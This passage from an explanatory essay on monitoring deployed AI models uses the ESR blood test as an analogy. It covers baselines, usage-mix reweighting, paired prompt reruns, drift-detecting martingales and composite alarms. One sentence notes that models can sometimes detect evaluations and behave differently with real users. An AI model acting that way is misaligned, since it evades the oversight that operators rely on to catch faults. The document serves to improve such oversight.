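The difference between this sensitivity and the UK's 42% may be due to chance. Only 55 of the 341 patients in the analysis had an infection, an inflammatory disease or cancer, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 40% to 66%, and includes the UK figure.

Dinant and colleagues calculated the specificity from 102 patients whose complaints had no detectable physical cause and went away by themselves. They left out 184 patients with other disorders, such as muscle pain, mild respiratory infections and irritable bowel syndrome. The predictive value does include them, and working backwards from it gives a specificity of about 89% for everyone without one of the target diseases. The researchers also chose the limit of 27 millimetres because it gave the best results in these same patients, which makes any test look better than it will in the next group. That limit is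 higher than the British ones, which ran from 11 millimetres for young women to 23 for the oldest men and so flagged many mild rises that the Dutch limit ignored.

Disease was also about twice as common among the Dutch patients, at 16%. If only 8.3% of them had been ill and the test had been just as accurate (with a specificity of 89%), the positive predictive value would have been about 31%. The difference in prevalence therefore explains roughly half of the gap between 48% and 15%, and the rest comes from the higher limit and differences in the patients and methods.

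Watson, Round and Hamilton point out in *Raised inflammatory markers* (2012) that almost all the diseases found through a raised ESR in the Dutch study were ones the GP had suspected before seeing the result. This matters more for screening than the percentages above, because a screen is meant to find disease that nobody suspects. The test is still useful for confirming suspicions, and Dinant and colleagues recommend it for patients in whom the GP is already considering an inflammatory disease or cancer.

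An AI index could look better than it is for the same reasons. Suppose a company tests one on five serious failures that everybody remembers and on fifty quiet weeks, then picks the limit that best separates them. This test leaves out the ambiguous weeks, with a slow server or an unpopular change of tone, and those weeks would produce most of the false alarms.

### Screening people who feel well

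Researchers have also measured the ESR in people with no symptoms, which is the closest match to a routine check on a model that seems to be working. Watson, Round and Hamilton summarise these studies, which are old and mostly small.

One study tested the ESR of 1,000 healthy Israeli airmen aged 18 to 33 every year for 15 years. The ESR stayed high in 44 of them, and ten of the 44 later developed a disease. Four of the ten had heart attacks and three had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. It is hard to say how much warning the ESR gave without knowing the rate of disease among the other airmen. In a study of 1,462 Swedish women without symptoms, 60% of the raised readings were temporary. None of the women with a raised ESR developed cancer, and doctors had found no cause in 46% of them after six years.

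The result was better in a group of 100 apparently healthy Americans over 70. Nine had an ESR above 30 millimetres for at least six months, and four of the nine had an undiagnosed illness. Two had polymyalgia rheumatica, one was anaemic and one had a shortage of all types of blood cell. Nine people is a very small sample, but the better result is plausible because undiagnosed illness is more common at that age and a reading that stays high for six months is stronger evidence than a single one.

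An AI operator can easily copy that last feature. A patient may have an ESR once in several years, but an operator can take a new reading from a deployed model every week and wait for several high readings before raising an alarm. Waiting delays detection further.

### What a reading of 100 means

Doctors have long distinguished an ESR above 100 millimetres per hour from a slightly raised one. According to the summary of a 1998 review by Brigden, reproduced by Medbullets, such a reading has a 90% predictive value for serious disease. Brigden writes in his 1999 article that fewer than 2% of these patients have no obvious cause.

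In the UK cohort, by contrast, 141 (36.3%) of the 389 patients whose ESR was 100 or more went on to have one of the diseases counted. Of these, 60 had an autoimmune condition, 59 had cancer and 36 had an infection, and a few had more than one.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The older studies mostly looked up the diagnoses of hospital patients. *Diagnostic Implications of Markedly Elevated Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate* (Wyler, 1977), for example, reviewed the records of 200 patients at the Massachusetts General Hospital and found infection in 35% and cancer in 15%. Such studies count a disease that was already known as an explanation. The British researchers excluded patients with recently diagnosed disease and counted how many of the rest received a new diagnosis. They also included only three groups of disease, which left out kidney disease, although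 Brigden lists it among the causes of extreme values. The other 64% were therefore not necessarily healthy.

Even among sicker or older patients, results vary with who is included. *Extremely elevated erythrocyte sedimentation rates* (2025) reports that most hospital inpatients with an ESR over 100 had a significant illness, and that infection and cancer made up two-thirds of cases. But in *Markedly elevated erythrocyte sedimentation rate in older adults* (2013), doctors found no specific cause in 28.2% of patients. Wyler noted that earlier American reports had found cancer in 58% of patients with extreme readings, almost four times his own figure.

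An extreme reading is still much stronger evidence than a mild one. In the UK cohort, the chance of new disease rose from 8.3% to 36.3% with an extreme reading. But a screen with a limit of 100 would have caught only 141 of the 6,620 ill patients, or about 2%. Similarly, alarms from an AI index with a very high limit would deserve attention, but the index would miss most faults, and users would probably have already noticed the ones it caught.

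### The case for the test

Defenders of the ESR say that it is cheap and simple, and that it helps when a doctor moderately suspects disease. To support its use as a "sickness index" in elderly people, Brigden relies mainly on a study of 142 residents of a long-term care hospital who had vague changes in health or new muscle or joint pain. A new disease was found in 7% of those with an ESR below 20 millimetres and 66% of those with an ESR above 50.

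The contrast is large partly because it leaves out everyone with a result between 20 and 50, the range GPs find hardest to interpret. The study also excluded residents with a disease already known to raise the ESR, and those in whom nobody suspected disease. Both exclusions are reasonable for a study of people in whom disease is moderately suspected, but they mean its results can't be used to defend screening.

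The argument from cost is weaker. The Bristol interview study mentions a hospital trust that processed over 120,000 requests for inflammatory markers in 2014 for £177,000, or about £1.50 each. At that price, 1,000 tests cost about £1,500, so the 710 extra GP appointments that follow would cost more than the tests if each appointment cost more than about £2.

The case for using the ESR is stronger when a doctor already moderately suspects disease. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of disease, and the ESR is only as accurate as in the UK cohort. A raised result increases the chance to 46% and a normal one lowers it to 24%. The doctor could reasonably use that difference to decide whether to order further tests this week or next month, though 24% is far too high to reassure the patient.

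For a deployed AI model, moderate suspicion would arise in the days after a company changes the weights, the servers or the harness, or when complaints appear on public forums. A rise in the index then would be stronger evidence of a problem than the same rise in an ordinary week. An operator could therefore set a lower alarm threshold for a few weeks after each change and a higher one for the rest of the year.

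## What does adjusting for age correct, and what does it hide?

Most laboratories raise the upper limit for the ESR with age and set it higher for women. This spares many healthy old people an investigation, but it may also treat readings raised by illness as normal.

### The usual rule

Miller, Green and Robinson published the best-known rule in the British Medical Journal in 1983. For a person aged $a$ years, the upper limit in millimetres is

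$$L_{\text{men}} = \frac{a}{2} \qquad L_{\text{women}} = \frac{a+10}{2}$$

The limit is therefore 15 for a man of 30 and 35 for a man of 70.

The rule is based on routine examinations of 27,912 adults aged 20 to 65, according to Barreiro's lecture *Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate*. Miller and his colleagues looked for the value that only 2% of people of a given age and sex exceeded. *Investigation on prediction formulae for calculating erythrocyte sedimentation rate* (Nishisako, Kunishima and colleagues, 2017) reports that this value rose from 11 millimetres in young men to about 30 at age 65, and from about 20 to 36 in women. The rule roughly fits those values with two linear formulas that a doctor can work out mentally.

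The rule fits the data poorly in places. It gives a woman of 20 a limit of 15, but the 2% line, the level that 2% of women exceeded, was about 20 for young women, so the rule flags more of them than intended. Only 1,076 participants were women, so about 22 readings, spread over 45 years of age, lay above the women's line. Nobody in the sample was over 65, so the limit of 35 for a man of 70 is an extrapolation.

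### The case for adjusting

The ESR rises with age. *Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate Reference Intervals Determined via VES-MATIC 5 and CUBE 30 Touch* reports results from 989 people. The median rose from 3 millimetres in the youngest men to 9 in the oldest, and from 8 to 11 in women. A limit that suits men of 25 would flag many healthy men of 75.

A single limit can also be too high for young people. Until January 2022 the University Hospitals of North Midlands (UHNM), in England, used a limit of 20 for all patients. UHNM's *Changes to Erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) reference range* lists the new limits as 10 for men and 16 for women aged 16 to 60, and 18 for men and 20 for women above that age. A reading of 15 in a 30-year-old man used to count as normal and now counts as high. Adjusting the limit can therefore catch more illness as well as prevent false alarms.

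*C-Reactive Protein versus Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate* (Alende-Castro, Alonso-Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that age itself matters. The study measured both markers in 1,472 adults in Spain with no known inflammatory disease, using the same limits at every age. In 72 people, ESR was high and CRP was normal, a combination that makes active inflammation less likely. The odds of this combination rose by 5.2% with each year of age, or about 4.6-fold over 30 years.

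*Factors influencing erythrocyte sedimentation rate in adults* analysed the same population and found that the link between ESR and age remained after accounting for weight, smoking, alcohol, exercise, haemoglobin and the size of the red cells, so anaemia and obesity don't explain it. Undiagnosed illness still might, because some illnesses raise the ESR and leave CRP normal. One of them is multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells that becomes more common with age.

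### Illness inside the normal range

Brigden notes that the rise in ESR with age may simply reflect more disease among the elderly. Researchers who set a limit by testing old people who seem healthy cannot exclude those with undiagnosed illnesses. If those illnesses raise the ESR, they also raise the limit.

A little hidden illness is enough to do this, because the limit is set so that only 2% of readings exceed it. Suppose 1,000 people aged 70 seem healthy. Of these, 970 are healthy and have readings below 20, while 30 have an undiagnosed disease and readings above 25. Only 20 people can exceed the limit, so ten of the ill people count as normal. These numbers are invented, but 3% is plausible, since the small American study of 100 apparently healthy people over 70 found four such cases.

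Dinant and colleagues came at the question from the other side. Instead of asking which readings are usual in healthy people, they asked which readings went with disease among their Dutch patients. The limits that best separated the ill from the well were about 12 for men and 28 for women, and the researchers saw no need to correct for age. They also fitted a formula that does without a limit:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.76 + 3.14\,\log_{10}(\text{ESR}) - 0.86\,s$$

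Here $p$ is the chance that the patient has an infection, an inflammatory disease or cancer, and $s$ is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. The formula omits age because it did not significantly improve the prediction. If old age raised the ESR harmlessly, a 70-year-old with an ESR of 30 should have been less likely to be ill than a 30-year-old with the same ESR. More frequent illness among older patients could have masked this effect, but the share of ill patients was between 11% and 17% in every age group up to 70.

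But the Dutch evidence is thin for the older patients in dispute. Only 54 of the 341 patients were over 70, and only about 13 of those were men in their seventies. The limit for men was also unstable. In a second study from Dinant's group, *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein measurement does not justify replacement of the erythrocyte sedimentation rate in daily general practice*, the best limit among 396 patients was 31. These results give little support for 12 as a fixed limit, but they don't support the age correction either.

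### A man of 70 with a reading of 30

This man's reading is normal under Miller's rule but more than twice the first Dutch limit. The Dutch formula gives him a 47% chance of disease if a GP had a reason to order the test.

Other sources also disagree on the limit. *Erythrocyte sedimentation rates in the elderly* (1991), a study of 194 randomly chosen old people in New Zealand, proposes age/3 for men and age/3 + 10 for women. The laboratory service for Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London gives men a limit of 14 from age 61 to 70 and 30 after that, according to Synnovis' *Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate*.

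| Source of the limit | Limit for a man of 70 | A reading of 30 is |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's rule | 35 | Normal |
| Dinant and colleagues, first study | 12 | High |
| Dinant's group, second study | 31 | Normal |
| New Zealand formula | 23 | High |
| Ranges reprinted by Brigden | 20 | High |
| UHNM | 18 | High |
| Synnovis | 14, then 30 from age 71 | High, then normal |

At the London hospitals, the man could have the same reading a year later and have it classified differently. A healthy man's blood doesn't change that abruptly at 71, so the difference comes from the choice of age bands.

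### Old people chosen for their health

One way to separate the effects of age from those of illness is to measure old people after excluding the ill as strictly as possible. Norwegian researchers came close to this in the 1990s by measuring 3,910 adults aged 20 to 90 who felt well, 93% of them blood donors. Only 5% of men had a sedimentation rate above 12 millimetres an hour at age 20, 14 at 55 and 19 at 90. For women, the corresponding values were 18, 21 and 23.

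Miller's limit for men rises from 10 at age 20 to 45 at age 90. The Norwegian limit rises much more slowly. It leaves 5% of people above it instead of 2%, which should make it lower than Miller's at every age, but it is higher at 20, so the choice of percentage cannot explain the slower rise. Ageing does seem to raise the ESR in healthy people, but by much less than Miller's rule allows. The figures for the very old are the least certain, because few people give blood at 85 and most of that group had probably passed no check beyond feeling well.

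Nishisako and colleagues used stricter selection criteria. They reviewed the records of 249 stable Japanese outpatients over 65, with an average age of 75, who had very low CRP and no anaemia or other blood disorder that affects the test. The median ESR was 6 millimetres in the men and 12 in the women, the same as the medians for Spanish men and women of all ages in *Factors influencing erythrocyte sedimentation rate in adults*. The exact match is partly luck, and selecting people with low CRP also excludes many with a high ESR. Still, a high ESR is clearly not an inevitable part of old age.

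The Japanese researchers concluded that Miller's rule works for the elderly, since most of their readings fell well below its limit. That shows the rule flags few healthy old people, but not how many ill ones it misses. A healthy 75-year-old man's typical reading of 6 could rise sixfold and still be under his limit of 37.5.

### What the higher limit costs

Hansen, Klefter and colleagues (2023), in *Is Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate Necessary for the Initial Diagnosis of Giant Cell Arteritis?*, compared the two kinds of limit in 94 Danish patients with suspected giant cell (temporal) arteritis. The patients' average age was 74, and 37 had the disease.

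| Limit | Ill patients flagged (of 37) | Other patients flagged (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 15 for men, 20 for women | 33 | 30 |
| Miller's rule | 24 | 20 |

Adjusting for age avoided ten false alarms but missed nine more cases of a disease that can cause blindness. Few doctors would accept that trade-off, but it looks better in screening, where illness is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 were ill and the accuracy stayed the same, the adjustment would avoid about 174 false alarms and miss two or three more ill people. Whether to adjust therefore depends partly on why the doctor ordered the test, and a laboratory that prints one limit on every report cannot take that into account.

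### Comparing people with their own past

A limit for men of 70 still treats all men of 70 alike. In 1974 the statistician Eugene Harris proposed a way to tell when that is a mistake, the index of individuality:

$$II = \frac{CV_{\text{within}}}{CV_{\text{between}}}$$

The index divides how much one person's readings vary around that person's average by how much those averages differ between people, both as percentages. A range drawn from the population is poor at detecting a change in an individual when the index is below about 0.6, but works well when it is above about 1.4.

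In an invented example, people average 50 on a test. Their personal averages have a standard deviation of 10, and each person's own readings have a standard deviation of 3, so the index is 0.3. A population limit two standard deviations above the mean is about 71. Someone whose readings average 40 must rise by 31, about ten times their own standard deviation, to be flagged as high, but someone who averages 68 may cross the limit by chance.

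Ordinary blood counts have personal averages of this kind. In a 2024 analysis of thousands of patients at an American medical centre, Foy and colleagues found that nine routine measurements, such as the number and size of the red cells, each fluctuated around a stable personal value, or set point. Together, the nine set points distinguished a typical healthy adult from 98% of other healthy adults, and the differences lasted at least 20 years. Some set points were associated with a higher risk of later disease and death, even though they were stable and within the normal range.

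The ESR was not one of the nine, but Thue, Sandberg and Fugelli (1994) give a rough idea of how much it varies within one person. For *The erythrocyte sedimentation rate in general practice*, they sent 13 case histories to 273 GPs and asked how large a change in ESR would make them act. In most of the cases, half of those who replied would have acted on a change of 10 millimetres or less. Changes of that size usually come from measurement error and normal biological variation, so a personal baseline for the ESR would have to ignore them.

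Even with that much noise, a few old readings could show whether an ESR of 30 is unusual for the man of 70. If his ESR has been between 27 and 31 for years, 30 is normal for him. If it has been between 5 and 8, it has risen by more than 20 millimetres, and his doctor should want to know why, even though 30 is within the limit Miller's rule sets for his age.

Personal baselines can hide illness too. If a man is already ill at his first test, his baseline includes the effect of the illness. If a disease raises the ESR by 2 millimetres a year, each yearly change will be within the noise, but after ten years the ESR will have risen by 20 millimetres. To detect this rise, the doctor has to compare the new reading with an old one as well as with the last one. Many healthy people have no old reading.

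### A test for any adjustment

Before adjusting for a variable, a doctor should ask whether it changes the reading harmlessly or stands in for something harmful. Adjusting for pregnancy is justified because pregnancy raises the ESR of healthy women and the effect goes away afterwards. Adjusting for age is only partly justified. Data from the Norwegian donors suggest a small harmless rise with age, but Miller's rule allows for a much larger one.

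Age can also stand in for a variable that nobody meant to adjust for. Some doctors adjust CRP for age, and Barreiro gives a limit of age/5 for men. But in the Spanish data, the link between age and CRP weakened once Alende-Castro and colleagues accounted for weight and other factors. Median CRP was four times as high in obese people as in people of normal weight. An age-adjusted limit for CRP therefore partly allows for excess weight, which is itself a health risk.

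Doctors have had the same dispute over adjusting kidney results for race. They estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and a widely used American equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The usual explanation was that Black patients had more muscle, but the evidence for this was weak. Patients generally had to score 20 or less to join the transplant waiting list, and the multiplier raised a score of 18 to 21. Hospitals began to drop it in 2017, and an equation without race followed in 2021, although some researchers warned that removing the adjustment also had risks.

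The most direct way to settle such disputes is to follow the people whose readings are normal under one limit but abnormal under the other. For the ESR, these include men of 70 with readings between 20 and 35. If they stay as healthy over the next few years as men of the same age with lower readings, the higher limit is right. If they fall ill more often, the adjustment is hiding disease. Researchers could check this in GP records like those of the British cohort.

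## How can a baseline follow changing usage without hiding a decline?

Adjusting an AI index for the usage mix can hide real problems, just as adjusting the ESR for age can hide illness. But the usage mix can change much faster than a patient's age, for example between Friday and Saturday.

### How fast usage changes

About 35% of conversations with Claude are personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, according to the June edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the model (Anthropic, 2026). Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

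Other changes last longer. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations in three months, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, and an influx of casual users explains some of the rise in personal use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The combined share for writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%.

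ChatGPT's traffic is changing too. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages on the consumer version fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Images and other multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Individual users also change their habits. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, they send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures cover only part of the traffic, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex.

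In Anthropic's studies, an AI model sorts the conversations into categories, and the way it sorts them can also change. Anthropic (2026) switched to a newer version of Claude as the classifier for the January edition of its index, noting that different models can give somewhat different results. An operator who replaces a classifier should run the old and new ones on the same week of traffic, so that a change in labeling isn't mistaken for a change in usage.

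### Why a raw average misleads

Models succeed more often at some tasks than at others. In the January data, Claude rated its own work as successful in 78% of conversations about managing personal life and 61% of those about software development. If the first rate held for all personal conversations and the second for all others, the rise in personal use each weekend would lift the average success rate from 67% to 69.5% without any change in the model.

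A raw average can hide a fault. In an invented example, coding makes up 60% of a model's traffic and succeeds 70% of the time, and writing makes up the other 40% and succeeds 90% of the time.

| | Coding share | Coding success | Writing success | Raw average | Average at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 70% | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| Coding grows, no fault | 80% | 70% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
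| Coding gets worse and shrinks | 40% | 65% | 90% | 80% | 75% |

Coding requests score lower than others, so the raw average falls when they make up a larger share of usage, even though the model is as good as before. When the model gets worse at coding, the average rises because users send fewer coding requests.

The last column reweights the results to the original mix. It averages the success rate of each task, $s_{k,t}$, with weights $w_k$ that never change:

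$$A_t = \sum_k w_k\, s_{k,t}$$

Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in young and old populations.

An operator can also keep the current mix and calculate the average it would produce at the old success rates. This is one way to obtain the baseline $B(u_t)$:

$$B(u_t) = \sum_k u_{k,t}\, b_k$$

Here $u_{k,t}$ is the current share of task $k$ and $b_k$ is its old success rate. When coding gets worse and shrinks, the expected average is 82% and the actual average is 80%. This 2-point gap is the loss across today's requests, while reweighting shows a loss of 3 points. If coding shrank to 10% of traffic, the gap would narrow to half a point, but the reweighted average would still show a loss of 3 because its weights are fixed. Reweighting can therefore reveal a fault even when the fault drives users away.

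They also make the index noisier. If the operator scores 1,000 conversations a week, the reweighted average has a standard error of about 1.5 points when coding makes up 40% of them and about 4 points when coding makes up 5%. A 3-point loss could therefore easily go unnoticed in a single week.

### Where reweighting fails

A new kind of task has no past success rate to use as a baseline. The operator can leave it out of the index until it has one, but for ChatGPT's multimedia messages that would have meant ignoring up to 7.8% of the traffic. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring by capability, which would pool data from related tasks. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary, and each occasionally omits information. The errors are too rare to stand out in any one task, but the pooled data show that they occur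 when the input is too long. An operator could extend this idea by giving a new summarising task the baseline of the older ones, though that baseline will be wrong if the new task is harder.

Tasks can also become harder without changing category. Anthropic estimated what each Claude Code session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average value rose by 27% in seven months, and by about 32% for sessions that fixed broken code. More valuable work isn't always harder, but the January index found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If coding success falls from 70% to 65%, the model may have declined, or users may be giving it bigger jobs. Finer categories would help to separate these explanations, but each would contain fewer conversations.

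The mix of users also affects the success rate. In the March index, users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer ones, and still about 3 points more often when Anthropic compared users on the same tasks. An influx of new users would therefore lower the average even after adjusting for task. Anthropic also warns that its long-standing users are the ones who stayed, and that it has no data on those who gave up.

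The most serious problem is that a fault can drive people away from a task, which also shifts the baseline. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs and other users abandoned 5% to 7%, although these figures don't show whether the users came back.

Suppose half the coding requests are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and half are hard and succeed 50% of the time, so the success rate for coding is 70%. A fault then cuts success on the hard requests to 30%, and users stop sending two-thirds of them. Easy requests now make up three-quarters of coding, so its success rate rises to 75%. Reweighting to the original shares of coding and writing gives an overall success rate of 81%, up from 78% before the fault.

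An operator can reduce this problem by following a fixed group of users, chosen by their usage before the change, and counting those who stop as well as those who stay. Clinical trial analysts do something similar when they keep patients who abandon a treatment in the group assigned to it. The operator can also adjust the baseline only for shifts with a known outside cause, such as a weekend, a tax deadline or a new customer. A sudden unexplained fall in coding requests is itself a reason to investigate.

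### Rolling and frozen baselines

A baseline needs old success rates as well as a usage mix. The operator has to decide how old those rates should be, with no accepted standard to follow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and lists drift detection among the unsolved difficulties.

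A rolling baseline is the easiest to maintain. Each week the operator compares the index with its average over the previous $m$ weeks, so new tasks and new users soon become part of what counts as normal. Unfortunately, so does a slow decline. If quality falls by $\delta$ a week, the gap between this week and the average of the previous $m$ weeks is always

$$\text{gap} = \delta\,\frac{m+1}{2}$$

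Suppose quality falls by 0.1 standard deviations a week, where the standard deviation measures the index's normal variation from week to week. If the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, each new score is only 0.25 standard deviations below it, far too little to distinguish from chance. After a year, quality has fallen by 5.2 standard deviations, but the gap is still 0.25, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than in the first months. A doctor who compares each of a patient's ESR results only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise for the same reason.

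The baseline also adjusts to sudden faults. If quality drops by 3 standard deviations and stays there, its gap from the baseline is 3 in the first week, 2.25 in the second and zero by the fifth. An operator who dismisses the early readings as temporary gets no further warning.

A frozen baseline always uses the same reference period. The slow decline above would then reach 3 standard deviations after 30 weeks. However, a frozen average of all traffic would set off an alarm whenever usage changed. The operator can avoid this by freezing the success rate of each task, $b_k$, while updating each task's share of traffic, $u_{k,t}$. The baseline then changes with the usage mix but not with the quality of the answers, provided that the task categories are fine enough and the fault doesn't change the mix.

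Frozen rates still go out of date. If coding success rises from 70% to 80% after an upgrade and later slips to 71%, a comparison with the original 70% would hide the 9-point drop. An operator could raise the reference rate after a confirmed improvement and lower it only when somebody has explained the decline.

### Rerunning the same prompts

Operators can keep changes in usage from affecting a comparison by sending the same set of prompts to the old and new versions of a system. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains how to detect small declines this way. The paper focuses mainly on changes that make models cheaper to run, such as storing numbers at lower precision.

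Comparing the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate sets of questions wastes information. Both versions answer the same questions, and they agree on most of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore use a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and counts only the questions on which the versions disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the old version gets right and $c$ the number that only the new version gets right. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The $p$-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

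$$p = \sum_{i=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 73% to 71%, with 50 questions that only the old version gets right and 30 that only the new one does. The paired test gives a $p$-value of about 0.017. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives about 0.16, which most people would attribute to chance.

The researchers ran 25,282 benchmark questions on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and on a variant that kept its working memory of the text at 8-bit precision. The variant's accuracy was 0.79 percentage points lower ($p = 1.69\times10^{-5}$). About 9% of the answers changed between right and wrong, with roughly 1,240 going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the test also detected a drop of 0.29 points ($p = 0.025$). That is close to the test's limit, because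 with the same number of questions and the same rate of disagreement, it would detect a true drop of 0.3 points only about two times in three.

Answers also change for harmless reasons. When the researchers reran the original model, or ran it on different hardware or with different serving software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The test flagged none of these runs. One 8-bit version changed 8.7% of the answers without losing any accuracy, so an alarm based on the number of changed answers would have flagged it wrongly.

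The test may also have found a fault it was not designed to find. The accuracy of a 4-bit version of the larger model fell from 57% to 18%, but it fell much less in a spot check with different serving software. Kübler and colleagues took this as a sign of a bug in the original serving software.

Results from several benchmarks can be combined in three ways. Pooling all the questions works best when a decline affects many tasks, and looking for the largest drop works best when it affects only one. Fisher's method, which combines the $p$-values of the separate benchmarks, is a compromise. Pooling can hide a decline in one task. One 8-bit version of a model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a $p$-value of 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave 0.014. Using all three tests increases the risk of a false alarm to as much as 15% if each has a 5% risk.

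The researchers suggest saving money by dropping questions whose answers rarely change. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 never changed between right and wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions still showed 89% of the changes caused by the 8-bit working memory. Dropping the stable questions is sensible for comparing versions at different precision, but riskier for an alarm meant to catch unexpected faults. A serving bug that garbles text could cause wrong answers to even the easiest questions, so an operator should keep some of them.

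Fixed prompts cannot detect problems in tasks that nobody thought to include. Benchmark questions are usually short, so they can miss a fault that appears only in long conversations or when an agent uses a particular tool. Benchmarks may also bypass the harness or servers that real users depend on. If the questions leak into training data, a new version can score higher without being better. Models can sometimes detect evaluations, as Rao and colleagues point out, so they may behave differently with real users.

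### Alarms that adapt to mild drift

Statisticians have also tried to build alarms that adjust to changing inputs by themselves. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows why this would be useful. In its experiments on individual answers and conversations, one fixed limit on a safety score worked about as well as more elaborate sequential tests. But the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the examples used to set the limit come from the same distribution as the real traffic, and they no longer do when usage changes.

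*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to keep a guarantee while the inputs change. The method measures how far the model's prediction for each new case was from the true outcome, then calculates $p_t$, the share of earlier cases with a larger error. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common if the model gets worse.

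The method accumulates this evidence like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against an even spread. In simplified form, the stake changes as

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[1 + \varepsilon_t\,(p_t - 0.5)\right]$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With a bet on small values, a $p_t$ of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and 13 such results in a row would multiply it more than a hundredfold. When nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. An alarm at a hundredfold gain therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

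WATCH adapts by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs, much as one would reweight tasks. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis and begins to see more young adults. If the earlier data include enough young adults, the weighted values stay evenly spread and no alarm follows. If the new patients are much older than any in the earlier data, or a new microbe makes the disease worse in children, the weighting cannot account for the errors and the stake grows. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both martingales rise, the patients have changed too much for the method to adapt. If only the main martingale rises, the relationship between patients and disease has probably changed.

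On medical spending data with a harmless change in inputs, the weighted method avoided the false alarms that the unweighted one raised. After harmful changes in the same data, it raised an alarm after an average of 115.8 cases, compared with 536.6 for an older method that tracks prediction failures directly. An operator who scores 100 conversations a week would wait just over one week instead of more than five. The advantage nearly disappears, with averages of 102 and 111 cases, under a less strict rule that limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

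Prinster and colleagues tested small neural networks on data with known outcomes, which operators of language models seldom have. Correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators commonly track drift in its inputs and outputs instead, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Another AI model could judge the answers, but the alarm would then depend on that model's judgment. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, where about 30% of correct solutions triggered false alarms, a model trained to check mathematical steps identified more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while relying on the answering model's own confidence identified about half.

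WATCH may also miss a slow decline. Until it detects a change in the inputs, it keeps adding new cases to the set it uses for comparison. If answers gradually got worse while users kept asking the same things, the worse answers would become part of the baseline. An operator could guard against this by freezing the comparison set from the start or by rerunning fixed prompts alongside WATCH.

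## How is a composite alarm computed, and how slow must it be?

Once an operator has a baseline for each signal, a composite alarm takes only simple arithmetic. The operator puts the signals on one scale, adds them, accumulates the total from week to week and sets a limit. Each step affects which faults the alarm detects and how quickly it detects them.

### From separate signals to one score

The operator starts with signals that should get worse under many different faults, such as retries, complaints and failed code tests. These come in different units, so the operator standardises each one:

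$$z_{i,t} = \frac{x_{i,t}-b_{i,t}}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the reading of signal $i$ in week $t$, $b_{i,t}$ is its baseline for that week's usage mix, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation in weeks with no known fault. A value of 1 means the signal is one standard deviation worse than expected.

Suppose users retry 8.6% of requests in a week when the baseline is 8.0% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points. The standardised value is 1.2. If complaints come out at 0.6 and failed tests at 0.9, the three values add up to 2.7. A sum of three signals also varies more than one signal does, so the operator divides it by its own standard deviation. For $K$ signals that vary independently, this gives

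$$Z_t = \frac{z_{1,t}+z_{2,t}+\dots+z_{K,t}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

The combined score is 2.7/√3, or about 1.56. A model with no fault would score at least that high in about 6% of weeks, so one such week is weak evidence of a fault.

The formula gives every signal the same weight, which is a sensible default when nobody knows which fault will come next. Choosing weights by judgement can go wrong. The Fatigue Index, for example, gave its largest weight to the signal that performed worst.

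### When adding signals helps

Suppose an operator has 20 independent signals and a fault makes all of them worse by 0.5 standard deviations. No single signal stands out, because each one is at least that bad in almost a third of weeks even when the model is healthy. But the combined score rises by 20 × 0.5/√20, or 2.24, and a healthy model's score is above 2.24 in only about 1% of weeks.

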